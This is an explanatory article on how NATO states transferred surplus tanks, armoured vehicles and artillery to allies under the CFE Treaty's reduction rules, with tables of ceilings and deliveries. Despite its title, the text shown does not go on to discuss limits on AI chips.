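# NATO's transfer of surplus tanks to allies under the CFE Treaty, and what it suggests for limits on AI chips

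## What did the CFE Treaty limit, and why did NATO states have tanks to spare?

Cascading was the informal name for the transfer of surplus tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery between NATO countries in the early 1990s. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which 22 states signed in 1990, obliged them to get rid of heavy weapons above agreed limits, mostly by destroying them. A NATO country with too many tanks could instead hand them to an ally, which would scrap older tanks of its own or, if it had room under its own limit, keep both sets. About 2,450 tanks had moved this way by the end of 1993, most of them to Turkey and Greece.

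The treaty allowed the transfers, but people disagreed about whether they belonged in a disarmament agreement. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations liked the result. Its pre-ratification report, *The CFE Treaty* (1991), estimated that the Soviet Union would have to give up about 23,000 weapons and the United States none, if the planned transfers went ahead. A later chapter, now online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Soviet Force Reductions*, added that the transfers would "modernize and strengthen NATO". A critic could cite the same facts against the transfers. Wallner's *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (1997) singled out Germany, which met a substantial part of its obligations by selling or giving weapons to allies instead of destroying them. Wallner thought the high cost of the approved destruction methods gave states a good reason to look for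 recipients.

### Two groups and five kinds of weapon

The treaty was a response to the Warsaw Pact's advantage in numbers. Before negotiations began, the Pact (the Soviet Union and its east European allies) had about 2.7 times as much of the relevant equipment in Europe as NATO, according to the count senators used in *Inspections and Verification*, a chapter now online from the Federation of American Scientists. Earlier talks in Vienna, mainly about troops in central Europe, had ended after 16 years without an agreement, largely because the two sides disputed how many soldiers the Pact had there. The new negotiations, which opened in Vienna in March 1989, concentrated on equipment.

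The treaty's preamble, available online from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the signatories' aims: a stable balance of forces "at lower levels than heretofore", an end to disparities that threatened stability, and above all an end to anyone's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive in Europe. The treaty was therefore meant both to reduce forces and to balance them. Transferring tanks between allies may keep the balance within the agreed limits but contribute less to reductions than destroying the tanks would.

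The treaty's two sides were the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria). The treaty's term for each side is a "group of States Parties". The phrase goes back to France, which did not want a treaty between blocs. It proved useful when the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, because the former members still counted as a group.

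Each group accepted the same limits:

| Category | Limit for each group |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

Weapons in these five categories are "treaty-limited equipment". Each group had to keep part of its ground equipment in designated storage, and could have at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units. No single state could hold more than roughly a third of the combined total for both groups, a limit that in practice affected only the Soviet Union.

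NATO at first wanted "tank" to mean a vehicle of 26 tonnes or more, while the Pact preferred anything over 16. They settled on at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle. The definition did not include age or quality, so a tank from the early 1950s counted the same as the newest model in the American army. This matters for cascading because a state could swap an old tank for a much better one without raising its count.

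The limits applied only in the "area of application", which was the member states' land in Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including islands. It excluded North America, Soviet territory east of the Urals and part of south-eastern Turkey. Before signing, the Soviet Union withdrew tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles beyond the Urals. American officials had told the Senate committee in 1990 to expect the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet weapons, but more than half of these had left Europe by the time the committee reported. The senators attributed the withdrawals partly to Soviet promises to leave eastern Europe and partly to the Soviet military's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. Moscow later pledged to eliminate 14,500 of the withdrawn weapons anyway. If weapons were still in the area at signature, a state could not meet its obligations by moving them out.

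Inside the area, the negotiators drew nested zones around Germany, with tighter limits towards the middle, where the two alliances had faced each other. The outermost zone, the "flank", had separate limits, which allowed each group no more than 4,700 tanks in active units there. NATO's part of the flank was Norway, Iceland, Greece and the covered part of Turkey. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, the flank limits were meant to calm fears that one alliance might try to go round the edge of the other. Countries on the flank were more immediately worried that Soviet forces leaving the centre would end up near their borders.

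### From group limits to national ones

The CFE Treaty limited each alliance as a whole to 20,000 tanks, so each had to divide its allowance among its members. The Warsaw Pact states did so in a formal treaty signed in Budapest on 3 November 1990. NATO's members agreed informally on their shares in Brussels shortly before the CFE Treaty was signed. Each state's share is its national ceiling, the most it may hold in a category. The CFE Treaty's term for this is "maximum level for holdings".

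A state with more weapons than its national ceiling allowed had a reduction liability, which was the number of weapons it had to destroy or otherwise reduce to reach that ceiling. The United States, for example, had a ceiling of 4,006 tanks and, at signature, a reduction liability of 1,898, according to a history by the US On-Site Inspection Agency on the Federation of American Scientists website. Other states held fewer weapons than their ceilings allowed and so had headroom. Turkey had headroom in some categories, which is why its holdings could grow during a period of disarmament, according to the same history.

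A state could reduce its tanks and armoured vehicles by destroying them, converting them to non-military use, putting them on static display or using them up as ground targets. It could also reduce some troop carriers by modifying them.

The treaty took effect later than planned. The 22 states signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, but all of them had to ratify it, and disputes over Soviet data and Soviet interpretations of the text held this up until the middle of 1991. A coup failed in Moscow that August, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year. Eight of its successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves in 1992. The parties began to apply the treaty provisionally on 17 July 1992, and it entered fully into force that November.

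The deadlines were counted from the July date. Each state had to complete at least 25 percent of its reduction liability in every category by November 1993 (16 months), 60 percent by November 1994 and all of it by November 1995 (40 months). The group and national limits became binding only then.

The two years between the treaty's signature and its entry into force helped states that wanted to move weapons elsewhere. Nassauer (1995), in *An Army Surplus*, pointed out that this gave Germany ample time to export weapons and to use the provisions that cut the cost of compliance. German officials told members of parliament in 1991 that exports would become harder after ratification. In the end Germany had to destroy far fewer weapons than it had assumed in 1990.

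### Where the surplus came from

The treaty on its own would not have left NATO with many spare western tanks. In late 1991 the Senate committee estimated that the alliance had to shed about 12,000 pieces of ground equipment, around 13 percent of its stock. About 10,000 of those had belonged to the East German army, which left about 2,000 pieces, in three categories of weapon, for all the other NATO armies combined. Yet the United States alone was 1,898 tanks over its ceiling. Both figures can be right only because other allies were below their ceilings, and because countries such as the United States had accepted ceilings well below what they held. They could accept these easily because they were planning smaller armies anyway.

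American plans made the largest difference. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told the committee in July 1991 that US military personnel there would fall to 150,000 by 1995, from 326,414 less than four years before. The army's presence was to shrink from about five and two-thirds divisions to two. Most of these troops were in Germany, and the army had to find somewhere to put their tanks. It could ship them home, as the treaty set no limits on equipment in general on American soil, but weapons already in Europe at signature still counted towards the reduction liability. The army also did not need the tanks, because it was shrinking from 28 divisions to 18 overall.

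Germany acquired surplus weapons at reunification in October 1990, when the West German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, took over the East German army's whole arsenal. Nassauer, using figures given to the German parliament, lists 2,342 tanks, 6,639 armoured vehicles and 2,465 artillery pieces, but warns that no reliable records exist. The Bundeswehr says it had to dispose of more than 15,000 large weapon systems and about 300,000 tonnes of ammunition. In its last weeks, the East German government had tried to sell much of this at very low prices, including 1,200 T-55 tanks offered under one contract at $10,000 each. The Bundeswehr moved to stop such sales, arguing that a united German army might want the weapons.

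German officials soon declared 98 percent of the East German tanks to be surplus. The equipment depended on Russian spare parts and did not meet German technical standards. Nassauer suspects that the Bundeswehr also wanted to avoid employing the East German specialists it would have needed if it had kept more of the equipment. The united Germany had accepted the limits that negotiators originally meant for West Germany alone. Because it took over a second army's weapons with no extra allowance to hold them, it had the second-largest reduction liability of any party.

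German forces were shrinking at the same time. In the reunification settlement, the government promised to cut them to 370,000 people, and the Bundeswehr gives a later target of 340,000. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium also announced cuts unrelated to the treaty. Galvin estimated that NATO's forces in the central region would be half their former size by 1995. He expected little change in Norway, Iceland, Greece and Turkey.

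So the armies with modern tanks were shrinking, while those of Greece and Turkey stayed large and had some of the oldest equipment in the alliance. Their tanks were old mainly because both countries had armed themselves since the late 1940s largely through American military aid, and much of that aid was equipment the US Army was replacing or had already replaced. The tanks were mostly M-47s and M-48s, both designs from the early 1950s. Neither country built its own tanks or could easily afford thousands of new ones, and each kept a large army partly because of the other, so both had reason to keep old tanks that still ran. Turkey had a further reason to keep them, because it went without American arms deliveries for several years in the 1970s after Congress imposed an embargo over the invasion of Cyprus.

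The Senate committee noted that newer weapons above one ally's ceiling could go to an ally with older ones, so that only the oldest in each category would have to be destroyed. By October 1991 NATO had a plan to move 2,578 tanks out of central Europe, mostly towards the edges of the treaty area, and the United States had marked most of its excess equipment for Turkey, Greece, Spain and Portugal.

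The CFE Treaty is now dormant. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023 (Graef, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*). NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty, which does not amount to terminating it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty)* (2025). In December 2026, the Russian negotiator Yulia Zhdanova told Sputnik Brasil that Russia ruled out new talks with the West on conventional arms until the West addresses what Moscow regards as the root causes of the present crisis (*Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas*, 2026).

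## How could a tank be given to an ally instead of being destroyed?

A state could give surplus tanks to another member of its group instead of destroying them if the recipient either had room for them under its own limit or agreed to scrap the same number. Under Article VIII, paragraph 8 of the CFE Treaty, this lowered the donor's reduction liability, the number of tanks it had to eliminate. The transfer did not itself count as a reduction, because the article's list of permitted methods, such as cutting weapons up or converting them to civilian use, does not include it.

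The rule relied on two figures, the national ceiling in Article VII and the reduction liability in Article VIII. States could change both after signing.

### National ceilings

Under Article VII, each state told all the others its ceilings within the group limits when it signed, and it alone was responsible for keeping to them after the 40-month reduction period. Without this rule, if a group had exceeded its limit of 20,000 tanks, every member might have been liable, and nobody could have said whose tanks were the extra ones.

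A state could change its ceilings by giving the other parties at least 90 days' notice. It could lower a ceiling without anyone's consent, but it could raise one only if the group's total stayed within the group limit. If the group had already shared out its whole allowance, another member had to give up the same number beforehand or at the same time. Members also had to consult one another about these changes. Otherwise, several allies might each have claimed the allowance one member gave up and together pushed the group over its limit.

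Under paragraph 6 of Article VII, if a state held fewer tanks than its ceiling allowed, its allies gained no right to the difference. Suppose Poland, with a ceiling of 1,730 tanks, had decided to keep only 1,500. Hungary could not have added the other 230 to its own ceiling. To raise its ceiling, Hungary would have needed Poland or another member of the eastern group to formally lower theirs.

To raise its tank ceiling, Hungary would have needed another eastern member to lower its own, because the eastern group had allocated all 20,000 of its permitted tanks, 13,150 of them to the Soviet Union. NATO members' ceilings totaled 19,142, which left 858 of NATO's 20,000 permitted tanks unallocated. A NATO member could therefore raise its ceiling a little without any ally lowering one, although the limits for particular zones restricted which members could do this.

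### Reduction liability

Article VIII(7) set a minimum for each state's reduction liability:

reduction liability ≥ (holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were larger) − national ceiling

A state that held 1,500 tanks at signature under a ceiling of 1,000 had to reduce at least 500. If it shipped 300 of its tanks to another continent before the treaty took effect, it still had to reduce 500, because the treaty counted its holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were larger. If it instead brought 100 more tanks into Europe before then, it had to reduce 600.

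This was a sensible precaution against states that might empty their depots before the inspectors arrived, but on its own it would have penalized gifts between allies. Suppose that A had an ally, B, which held 700 tanks under a ceiling of 900, and that A gave B 500 tanks before the treaty entered into force. A would then have held 1,000 tanks, its ceiling, but would still have had to destroy 500 because of what it held at signature. B would have held 1,200 and had to destroy 300. Together they would have had to destroy 800 tanks, compared with 500 without the transfer.

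Paragraph 7 therefore begins with an exception for whatever paragraph 8 provides, and paragraph 8 is where the negotiators made room for cascading.

### Passing the liability on

Under paragraph 8, a state could lower its reduction liability, the number of weapons it had to scrap, only if one or more members of its group notified a matching change before it did or at the same time. An ally could notify an increase in its holdings, as long as it stayed within its ceiling, or an increase in its own reduction liability. Because the ally's notice could not come later than the donor's, some state was always responsible for each surplus tank.

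The US State Department told the Senate in 1991 that paragraph 8 was drafted so that states with unwanted equipment could "cascade" it to allies instead of destroying it. It expected the recipients to be either allies whose holdings were below their treaty limits or allies willing to take on a larger obligation to reduce their own holdings in return for newer or better equipment.

A transfer's effect on the number of tanks destroyed depended entirely on the recipient's headroom, as A and B illustrate. In the last column below, the only change is that B's ceiling is 700, which leaves it no headroom.

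| | No transfer | A gives B 500 tanks; B's ceiling is 900 | A gives B 500 tanks; B's ceiling is 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A destroys | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| B destroys | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| **Both destroy** | **500** | **300** | **500** |
| A keeps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B keeps | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| **Both keep** | **1,700** | **1,900** | **1,700** |

If B has 700 tanks and a ceiling of 900, it has room for 200 of the 500 tanks and has to scrap 300 of its old ones to keep the rest. The two allies therefore end up with 200 more tanks than if A had destroyed its surplus. With a ceiling of 700, B has to scrap a tank for every one it receives. The allies destroy just as many tanks as they would have without the transfer, but B gets to replace 500 of its oldest tanks with better ones.

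In general, a transfer reduced the number of weapons a group had to destroy by the number transferred or by the number the recipient could add before reaching its ceiling, whichever was smaller. The State Department acknowledged this to the Senate. It said that if every member of a group was at or above its ceiling, and the ceilings added up to the group limit, cascading weapons from one member to another could not change how many the group had to destroy. It also said that cascading could lower that number where members were below their ceilings, and that many NATO members were below theirs in several categories.

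The 1,900 tanks in the middle column would not have broken any limit. B was already entitled to 900 tanks and could have bought 200 new ones if it had the money. Cascading gave B a cheap way to use an allowance it might otherwise have left unused. The disagreement over whether the transfers betrayed the treaty's aims was partly about whether this matters.

The matching increase in B's liability under paragraph 8 had to be in the same category, so B could not take a tank and scrap a howitzer. But the treaty did not distinguish between tanks by age or quality, so B could meet its new liability with its worst tanks and had a strong incentive to do so.

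### How much headroom did NATO have?

The table gives the tank ceilings of the countries that NATO expected to be the main donors and recipients. It also gives the number of tanks each country held in November 1990, according to figures published in 1991 by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

| State | Tank ceiling | Tanks held | Difference | Armoured combat vehicle ceiling | Armoured combat vehicles held | Difference |
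|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Donors* | | | | | | |
| United States | 4,006 | 5,904 | 1,898 over | 5,372 | 5,747 | 375 over |
| Germany | 4,166 | 7,000 | 2,834 over | 3,446 | 8,920 | 5,474 over |
| Netherlands | 743 | 913 | 170 over | 1,080 | 1,467 | 387 over |
| Italy | 1,348 | 1,246 | 102 under | 3,339 | 3,958 | 619 over |
| *Recipients* | | | | | | |
| Turkey | 2,795 | 2,823 | 28 over | 3,120 | 1,502 | 1,618 under |
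| Greece | 1,735 | 1,879 | 144 over | 2,534 | 1,641 | 893 under |
| Spain | 794 | 854 | 60 over | 1,588 | 1,256 | 332 under |
| Portugal | 300 | 146 | 154 under | 430 | 247 | 183 under |
| Denmark | 353 | 419 | 66 over | 316 | 316 | none |
| Norway | 170 | 205 | 35 over | 225 | 146 | 79 under |

Portugal and Italy were the only NATO members with fewer tanks than their ceilings allowed, and together they had room for 256 more. The other members had a combined surplus of 5,480. If no state had changed its ceiling, cascading could have saved NATO from destroying at most 256 tanks, or about 5 percent of the surplus. Greece and Turkey, which were to receive the most tanks, were already slightly over their ceilings, so they had to get rid of an old tank for every western one they accepted.

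By contrast, Turkey could more than double its holdings of armoured combat vehicles, and Greece could increase its own by half. NATO's members had 7,511 surplus vehicles and headroom for 3,105, so cascading could in theory have spared about 41 percent of the surplus from destruction. For artillery, only Portugal and Turkey had headroom, and they could take 188 of the 2,646 surplus pieces.

The claim that cascading let NATO keep weapons it should have destroyed is therefore much stronger for armoured vehicles than for tanks, at least judging by the ceilings of November 1990. For tanks, cascading mainly let allies replace existing ones.

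NATO had left 858 tanks of its allowance unallocated. A recipient with no headroom could have claimed part of this spare allowance, waited out the 90 days and then accepted tanks without scrapping any. If members had claimed all 858 and also filled their existing headroom, they could have avoided destroying 1,114 tanks. But the countries most interested in more tanks were on the flank and could not use the spare allowance.

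All six eastern states held more tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery than their ceilings allowed. They had the same legal right to cascade as NATO did. But because every state was over its ceilings and there were no unallocated tanks, they could only have traded newer tanks for older ones, without reducing the number they had to destroy. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations reported that they apparently had no plans to cascade anything.

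### The flank limit

Each group could have 4,700 tanks in active units on the flank. On NATO's side, Greece had a ceiling of 1,735, Turkey 2,795, Norway 170 and Iceland none:

1,735 + 2,795 + 170 + 0 = 4,700

NATO had given its flank members every tank the treaty permitted in the flank. The flank limit formally applied only to tanks in active units, but Greece and Turkey could not keep extra tanks in storage. The treaty let NATO put its designated storage sites only in countries outside the flank, and a tank in any other kind of storage counted as belonging to an active unit. (The Soviet Union had negotiated an exception that let it store up to 1,000 tanks in two of its flank districts.) The limit therefore capped all the tanks that NATO's flank members held in the area of application.

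This is also why NATO's spare allowance was all outside the flank, where Turkey and Greece could not use it. The treaty limited each group to 15,300 tanks in the countries outside the flank, and the ceilings of NATO members there added up to 14,442, which left 858 unallocated.

A flank state could have raised its tank ceiling only if another flank state had lowered its own. Norway could have lowered its ceiling by at most 170 tanks. For Greece or Turkey to gain more than that, the other would have had to lower its ceiling, which was unlikely.

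In November 1990, Greece, Turkey and Norway together held 4,907 tanks, 207 more than the limit. They had to get rid of those 207 even if they received no tanks, plus one more for each tank they did receive. If allies sent them 1,000 tanks, they had to scrap 1,207. Cascading could modernize NATO's flank armies, but it could not leave them with more tanks within the area of application than they had started with.

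NATO's flank ceilings were 5,879 armoured combat vehicles and 5,928 artillery pieces, just below the limits of 5,900 and 6,000. The ceilings capped growth in both categories, but NATO could still add more than 2,500 armoured combat vehicles on the flank before reaching its ceiling.

SIPRI also mentions a limit of 459 tanks on transfers into the flank, with no more than 153 for any one country. This limit did not make cascading on the scale NATO planned illegal, because it comes from Article V, which covers temporary deployments and not permanent transfers. Allies could temporarily send up to that many extra tanks to flank countries, for example in a crisis, if they notified the other parties when the deployment started and again after it ended. The tanks still belonged to the state that had sent them, and recipients could not use the allowance to exceed their ceilings.

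### What a recipient had to scrap

The scheme relied heavily on recipients scrapping old weapons, so the treaty's rules on scrapping mattered as much as its rules on transfer. The most important scrapping rule, Article VIII(5), allowed a state to count a weapon towards its reduction liability only if it had declared the weapon present in the area of application at signature. Without this rule, a state could have brought wrecks to Europe from elsewhere and cut them up in place of working tanks. It also prevented Turkey from meeting its liability with old tanks that had been in its exempt south-east when the treaty was signed.

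The other rules applied to recipients just as they would have applied to donors. A state had to carry out most reductions at sites it had notified in advance, and could run no more than 20 sites at a time, so that the other group had a realistic chance of inspecting them all. It could not refuse these inspections. A tank counted toward the state's holdings until the state had completed the approved procedure and notified the other parties. The state could have another country cut up its tanks, but it was still responsible if that country did the job badly.

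Inspectors could check that Greece, for instance, was destroying as many tanks as it had promised, but no rule gave them a say in which tanks it chose.

Besides cascading, states could avoid destroying weapons by exporting them. The treaty, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), did not count weapons awaiting export, as long as this was consistent with the state's "normal practices". The Senate committee reported that Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had sharply increased their export plans in the 90 days after signature. Czechoslovakia intended to export about 5,560 weapons, including some 300 T-72 tanks to Syria, and Bulgaria about 1,326. The United States and others objected that this was hardly normal. The exports would have cut Czechoslovakia's liability considerably, and no ally would have had to scrap anything in return.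 Paragraph 8 was fairly strict by comparison, because a surplus tank transferred under it still counted under the treaty.

### Transfers could start before destruction

States could begin cascading tanks to allies as soon as they had signed the treaty. The treaty's *Protocol on the Provisional Application of Certain Provisions* (1990) put some of its rules into effect on 19 November 1990, before ratification. These included the right to change ceilings, the requirement that scrapped weapons had been in the area at signature, and paragraph 8.

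According to the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, the parties included paragraph 8 so that groups could shift equipment among their members early, which would give them the best opportunity to modernise and reduce the burden on individual states. The rule about what had been in the area at signature had to start at the same time, or states could have used the wait for ratification to import scrap. (The list also includes the duty to notify reduction liabilities within 30 days of entry into force. This could not possibly apply before entry into force, and the department concluded that it was there by mistake.)

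None of the rules on the list required anyone to destroy a weapon. That duty began only when the parties started to apply the whole treaty. *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) records that they agreed to do so at a conference in Helsinki on 10 July 1992. The early rules were originally to last 12 months unless all the parties agreed to extend them. They must have agreed, because they convened the Helsinki conference under one of those rules 20 months after signature.

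This head start helped because the treaty's interim targets were percentages of a state's liability. A state that had transferred half of its surplus before the reduction period began had half as much to destroy by each deadline.

The United States seems to have made little use of the head start. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's history, the US liability was 1,898 tanks both at signature and at entry into force. One reason may be that the president had no specific legal authority for the transfers until December 1991, when Congress passed the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. In the Congressional Record's *House Debate on Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* (1991), Dante Fascell, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had told members that the programme would let the United States, Germany and other allies "adjust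 their reduction liabilities", and nobody in the House spoke against it.

The act covered only tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery that were in American stocks inside the treaty's area of application when it was signed, and that US forces there did not need. The programme was therefore limited to the American surplus under the treaty, and the army could not use it to send allies tanks from depots in the United States.

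It is not entirely clear how long donors had to transfer their equipment. The Senate committee reported that they would have to finish within 16 months of entry into force to avoid destroying it. Paragraph 8 contains no such deadline, and Congress gave the president the full 40 months. The committee was probably thinking of the first interim target, which was a quarter of the liability. A donor whose allies had not collected their tanks by then would have had to start destroying some of them.

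If the United States had transferred no tanks by the 16-month mark, it would have had to destroy 475, a quarter of the 1,898, rising to 1,139 by 28 months. It could still have given away the rest. Transfers could therefore continue after 16 months, but delay beyond that point would leave a donor with fewer tanks to give away. NATO planned to finish the transfers by then.

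## Who gave what to whom, and who paid?

By the end of 1993, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy had given six of their allies 4,206 weapons: 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 artillery pieces. Turkey and Greece received about three quarters of them. The recipients paid nothing for the weapons, and NATO members shared much of the cost of shipping and repair.

### The NATO plan

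NATO's defence ministers endorsed the NATO Equipment Transfer Plan in December 1990, less than three weeks after the treaty was signed. According to NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1990), they saw it as a chance to replace older equipment in some allied armies with surplus modern equipment from others. It would also serve the alliance's long-standing aim of helping Greece, Portugal and Turkey modernise their forces.

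The plan seems to have been a collection of bargains between individual countries. SIPRI's *Verification of the CFE Treaty* reproduces a list, originally from the trade newspaper *Defense News*, of the weapons that each recipient had arranged to accept by 11 December 1990. Denmark and Norway already used the German Leopard 1 tank and were to get more of them, although Norway's deal was not yet final. Spain and Portugal were to get American M60s, and Greece and Turkey a mixture of the two models. (The list gives Portugal 800 M60s. This must be a misprint for 80, since Portugal's ceiling was 300 tanks.)

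NATO's Infrastructure Committee and a related payments committee oversaw the programme, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO 1993). The US military's European Command managed the American part.

The table below compares the tanks each country received with those in an early US executive branch plan, probably from the winter of 1990–91. The plan is printed with a Congressional Budget Office memo that follows *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences*, the farewell statement of Woolsey, the chief American negotiator.

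| Recipient | Tanks in the early plan | Tanks received |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,052 | 1,017 |
| Greece | 804 | 840 |
| Spain | 532 | 311 |
| Denmark | 110 | 110 |
| Norway | 0 | 92 |
| Portugal | 80 | 80 |
| Italy | 22 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2,600** | **2,450** |

The biggest change from the early plan was that Spain took 221 fewer tanks. The United States still gave away as many as it had intended, so the M60s that Spain did not take must have gone to Greece and Turkey, probably in place of German tanks. The early plan names donors for only 2,163 of the 2,600 tanks, and Germany was presumably going to supply the other 437. In the end it supplied 287, of which 85 went to Turkey and none to Greece. Greece and Turkey together received 1,857 tanks, one more than planned.

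In October 1991 NATO planned to transfer 2,578 tanks, 1,114 armoured combat vehicles and 180 artillery pieces. It ultimately transferred 5 percent fewer tanks and 14 percent more armoured combat vehicles than planned, but more than two and a half times as many artillery pieces. The United States gave exactly 180 artillery pieces, and Germany and the Netherlands together gave the other 302, so the October plan probably covered only American artillery.

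### The final count

The US Defense Department compiled the final figures in August 1994.

| Donor | Recipient | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Turkey | 932 | 250 | 72 |
| | Greece | 671 | 150 | 84 |
| | Spain | 311 | 100 | 24 |
| | Portugal | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| | Norway | 0 | 136 | 0 |
| | *Total* | *1,994* | *636* | *180* |
| Germany | Denmark | 110 | 0 | 0 |
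| | Norway | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| | Turkey | 85 | 187 | 131 |
| | Greece | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| | Portugal | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| | *Total* | *287* | *437* | *131* |
| Netherlands | Greece | 169 | 0 | 171 |
| | Portugal | 0 | 104 | 0 |
| | *Total* | *169* | *104* | *171* |
| Italy | Turkey | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| **All donors** | | **2,450** | **1,274** | **482** |

Adding up the deliveries by recipient gives the following shares:

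| Recipient | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,017 (42%) | 534 (42%) | 203 (42%) |
| Greece | 840 (34%) | 350 (27%) | 255 (53%) |
| Spain | 311 (13%) | 100 (8%) | 24 (5%) |
| Denmark | 110 (4%) | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 92 (4%) | 136 (11%) | 0 |
| Portugal | 80 (3%) | 154 (12%) | 0 |

The United States supplied 81 percent of the tanks, half of the armoured combat vehicles and 37 percent of the artillery. It gave away more than the treaty required it to cut, transferring 1,994 tanks against a required 1,898, 636 armoured combat vehicles against 375, and 180 artillery pieces against 109. The Netherlands transferred 169 of its 170 surplus tanks to Greece.

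The plan made much less difference for Germany. The 287 tanks it gave away were about a tenth of the 2,834 it had to shed. Counting tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery together, it gave away 855 weapons, or 8 percent of its surplus. But Wallner judged that Germany met a substantial part of its obligations by selling or giving weapons to NATO allies. Either Wallner was also counting transfers outside the NATO plan, or that description is too strong.

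Under its own military aid programme, Germany also gave Greece 501 East German BMP-1 armoured vehicles and Turkey 300 BTR-60s, according to Nassauer. He adds that deliveries before the treaty's ratification were ordinary military exports, and only later ones had to follow the rules on cascading. Both countries therefore received German weapons through two overlapping channels, which makes it harder to say how many weapons were part of the NATO plan.

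### How modern were the weapons?

The ministers' communiqué called the surplus modern, but it was modern only compared with what it replaced. The M60 tank entered American service in 1960, and the US Army had been replacing it with the M1 Abrams since 1980. American factories were still building M60s in the 1980s, however, so individual vehicles could be much newer than the design. The Leopard 1 dates from 1965, and by 1990 Germany's best tank was the Leopard 2. Both the M60 and the Leopard 1 were clearly better than the M-47s and M-48s of Greece and Turkey. Most of the armoured combat vehicles were M113s, a tracked troop carrier from 1960, and the planned artillery consisted of 155-millimetre guns.

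The donors kept their best equipment. According to Nassauer, the Bundeswehr had 2,054 Leopard 1s and 2,124 Leopard 2s in 1991, and planned to keep 672 Leopard 1s and 1,712 Leopard 2s in a smaller army. That left nearly 1,400 Leopard 1s it could have given away, so a shortage of tanks cannot explain why it gave so few. The recipients' ceilings and the supply of free American M60s are more likely reasons.

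The American army could also spare its tanks easily. It kept large reserves in Europe to replace wartime losses, and according to the Congressional Budget Office memo printed with Woolsey's statement, the United States could meet its ceilings by drawing on these reserves, without withdrawing or disbanding any units. The treaty would therefore save it little more than the cost of storage, unless it also chose to cut its forces.

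### Other counts of the transfers

On 20 October 1993, Lord Kennet asked the British government how many weapons Greece and Turkey were receiving. Baroness Chalker replied with figures "to date", which appear in Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament. They differ from the final American figures:

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Hansard | 837 | 550 | 72 |
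| Turkey, final | 1,017 | 534 | 203 |
| Greece, Hansard | 843 | 150 | 255 |
| Greece, final | 840 | 350 | 255 |

Late German deliveries probably explain two of the gaps. Turkey was 131 artillery pieces short of its final figure, and Greece was 200 armoured combat vehicles short. Each shortfall equals the number Germany supplied. It looks as if neither shipment had arrived by October, or the British government had not yet counted them.

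Turkey's missing 180 tanks are harder to account for. Even if all 85 German tanks were still to come, 95 American ones must also have been undelivered, yet GAO reported that the United States had completed its transfers before November. The American tanks either arrived within a few weeks or were already in Turkey when Baroness Chalker gave an outdated figure. Late deliveries also cannot explain why the British figures exceed the final ones by three tanks for Greece and 16 armoured combat vehicles for Turkey, but these differences are too small to matter much.

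The British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank in London and Washington, had published higher numbers a few months earlier. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993), a report for *The Independent*, cited BASIC's count of 916 tanks delivered to Greece and 1,057 to Turkey by July 1993. Both figures exceed the final totals. The Turkish figure is only five more than the 1,052 in the early American plan, so BASIC may have counted promised tanks as delivered. BASIC also put Turkey's original stock at 3,928 tanks, while Turkey declared 2,823 under the treaty. The higher number may include tanks in the south-east, which the treaty did not cover.

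The final American figures are the best available for the whole programme. The United States, the main donor, produced them after the transfers, and its total for the tanks it gave is within one tank of GAO's separate figure.

### What the American law allowed

The December 1991 law that authorised the American transfers, now in the US Code as *Transfer of Certain CFE Treaty-Limited Equipment to NATO Members*, gives the programme three purposes: to strengthen NATO's forces, to make their equipment more standardised and better able to work together, and to share the burden of defence better within the alliance. Saving money and reducing the number of weapons in Europe are not among them, although the transfers had to comply with American obligations under the treaty.

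The president could transfer the weapons free of charge, but the law treated the transfers as sales for re-export purposes, so the usual American restrictions on passing arms to a third country applied. The president also had to ensure that the transfers did not upset the military balance in the eastern Mediterranean. The executive branch had asked for authority to provide follow-on support for the weapons, but the bill's sponsors removed that provision after some members of Congress raised concerns.

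The president had to notify the foreign affairs committee in each house at least 15 days before any transfer. Congress also required a report by 1 February each year that listed American transfers to each recipient, explained how they served the three purposes, and listed the transfers that every other country in either group had made under the treaty. The Defense Department's count of August 1994 has almost the same title as the law and probably comes from this reporting requirement. If so, a full public record of the transfers exists because Congress required it.

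The authority expired 40 months after the treaty entered into force, except for transfers the president had already given notice of. The United States finished about two years before that deadline.

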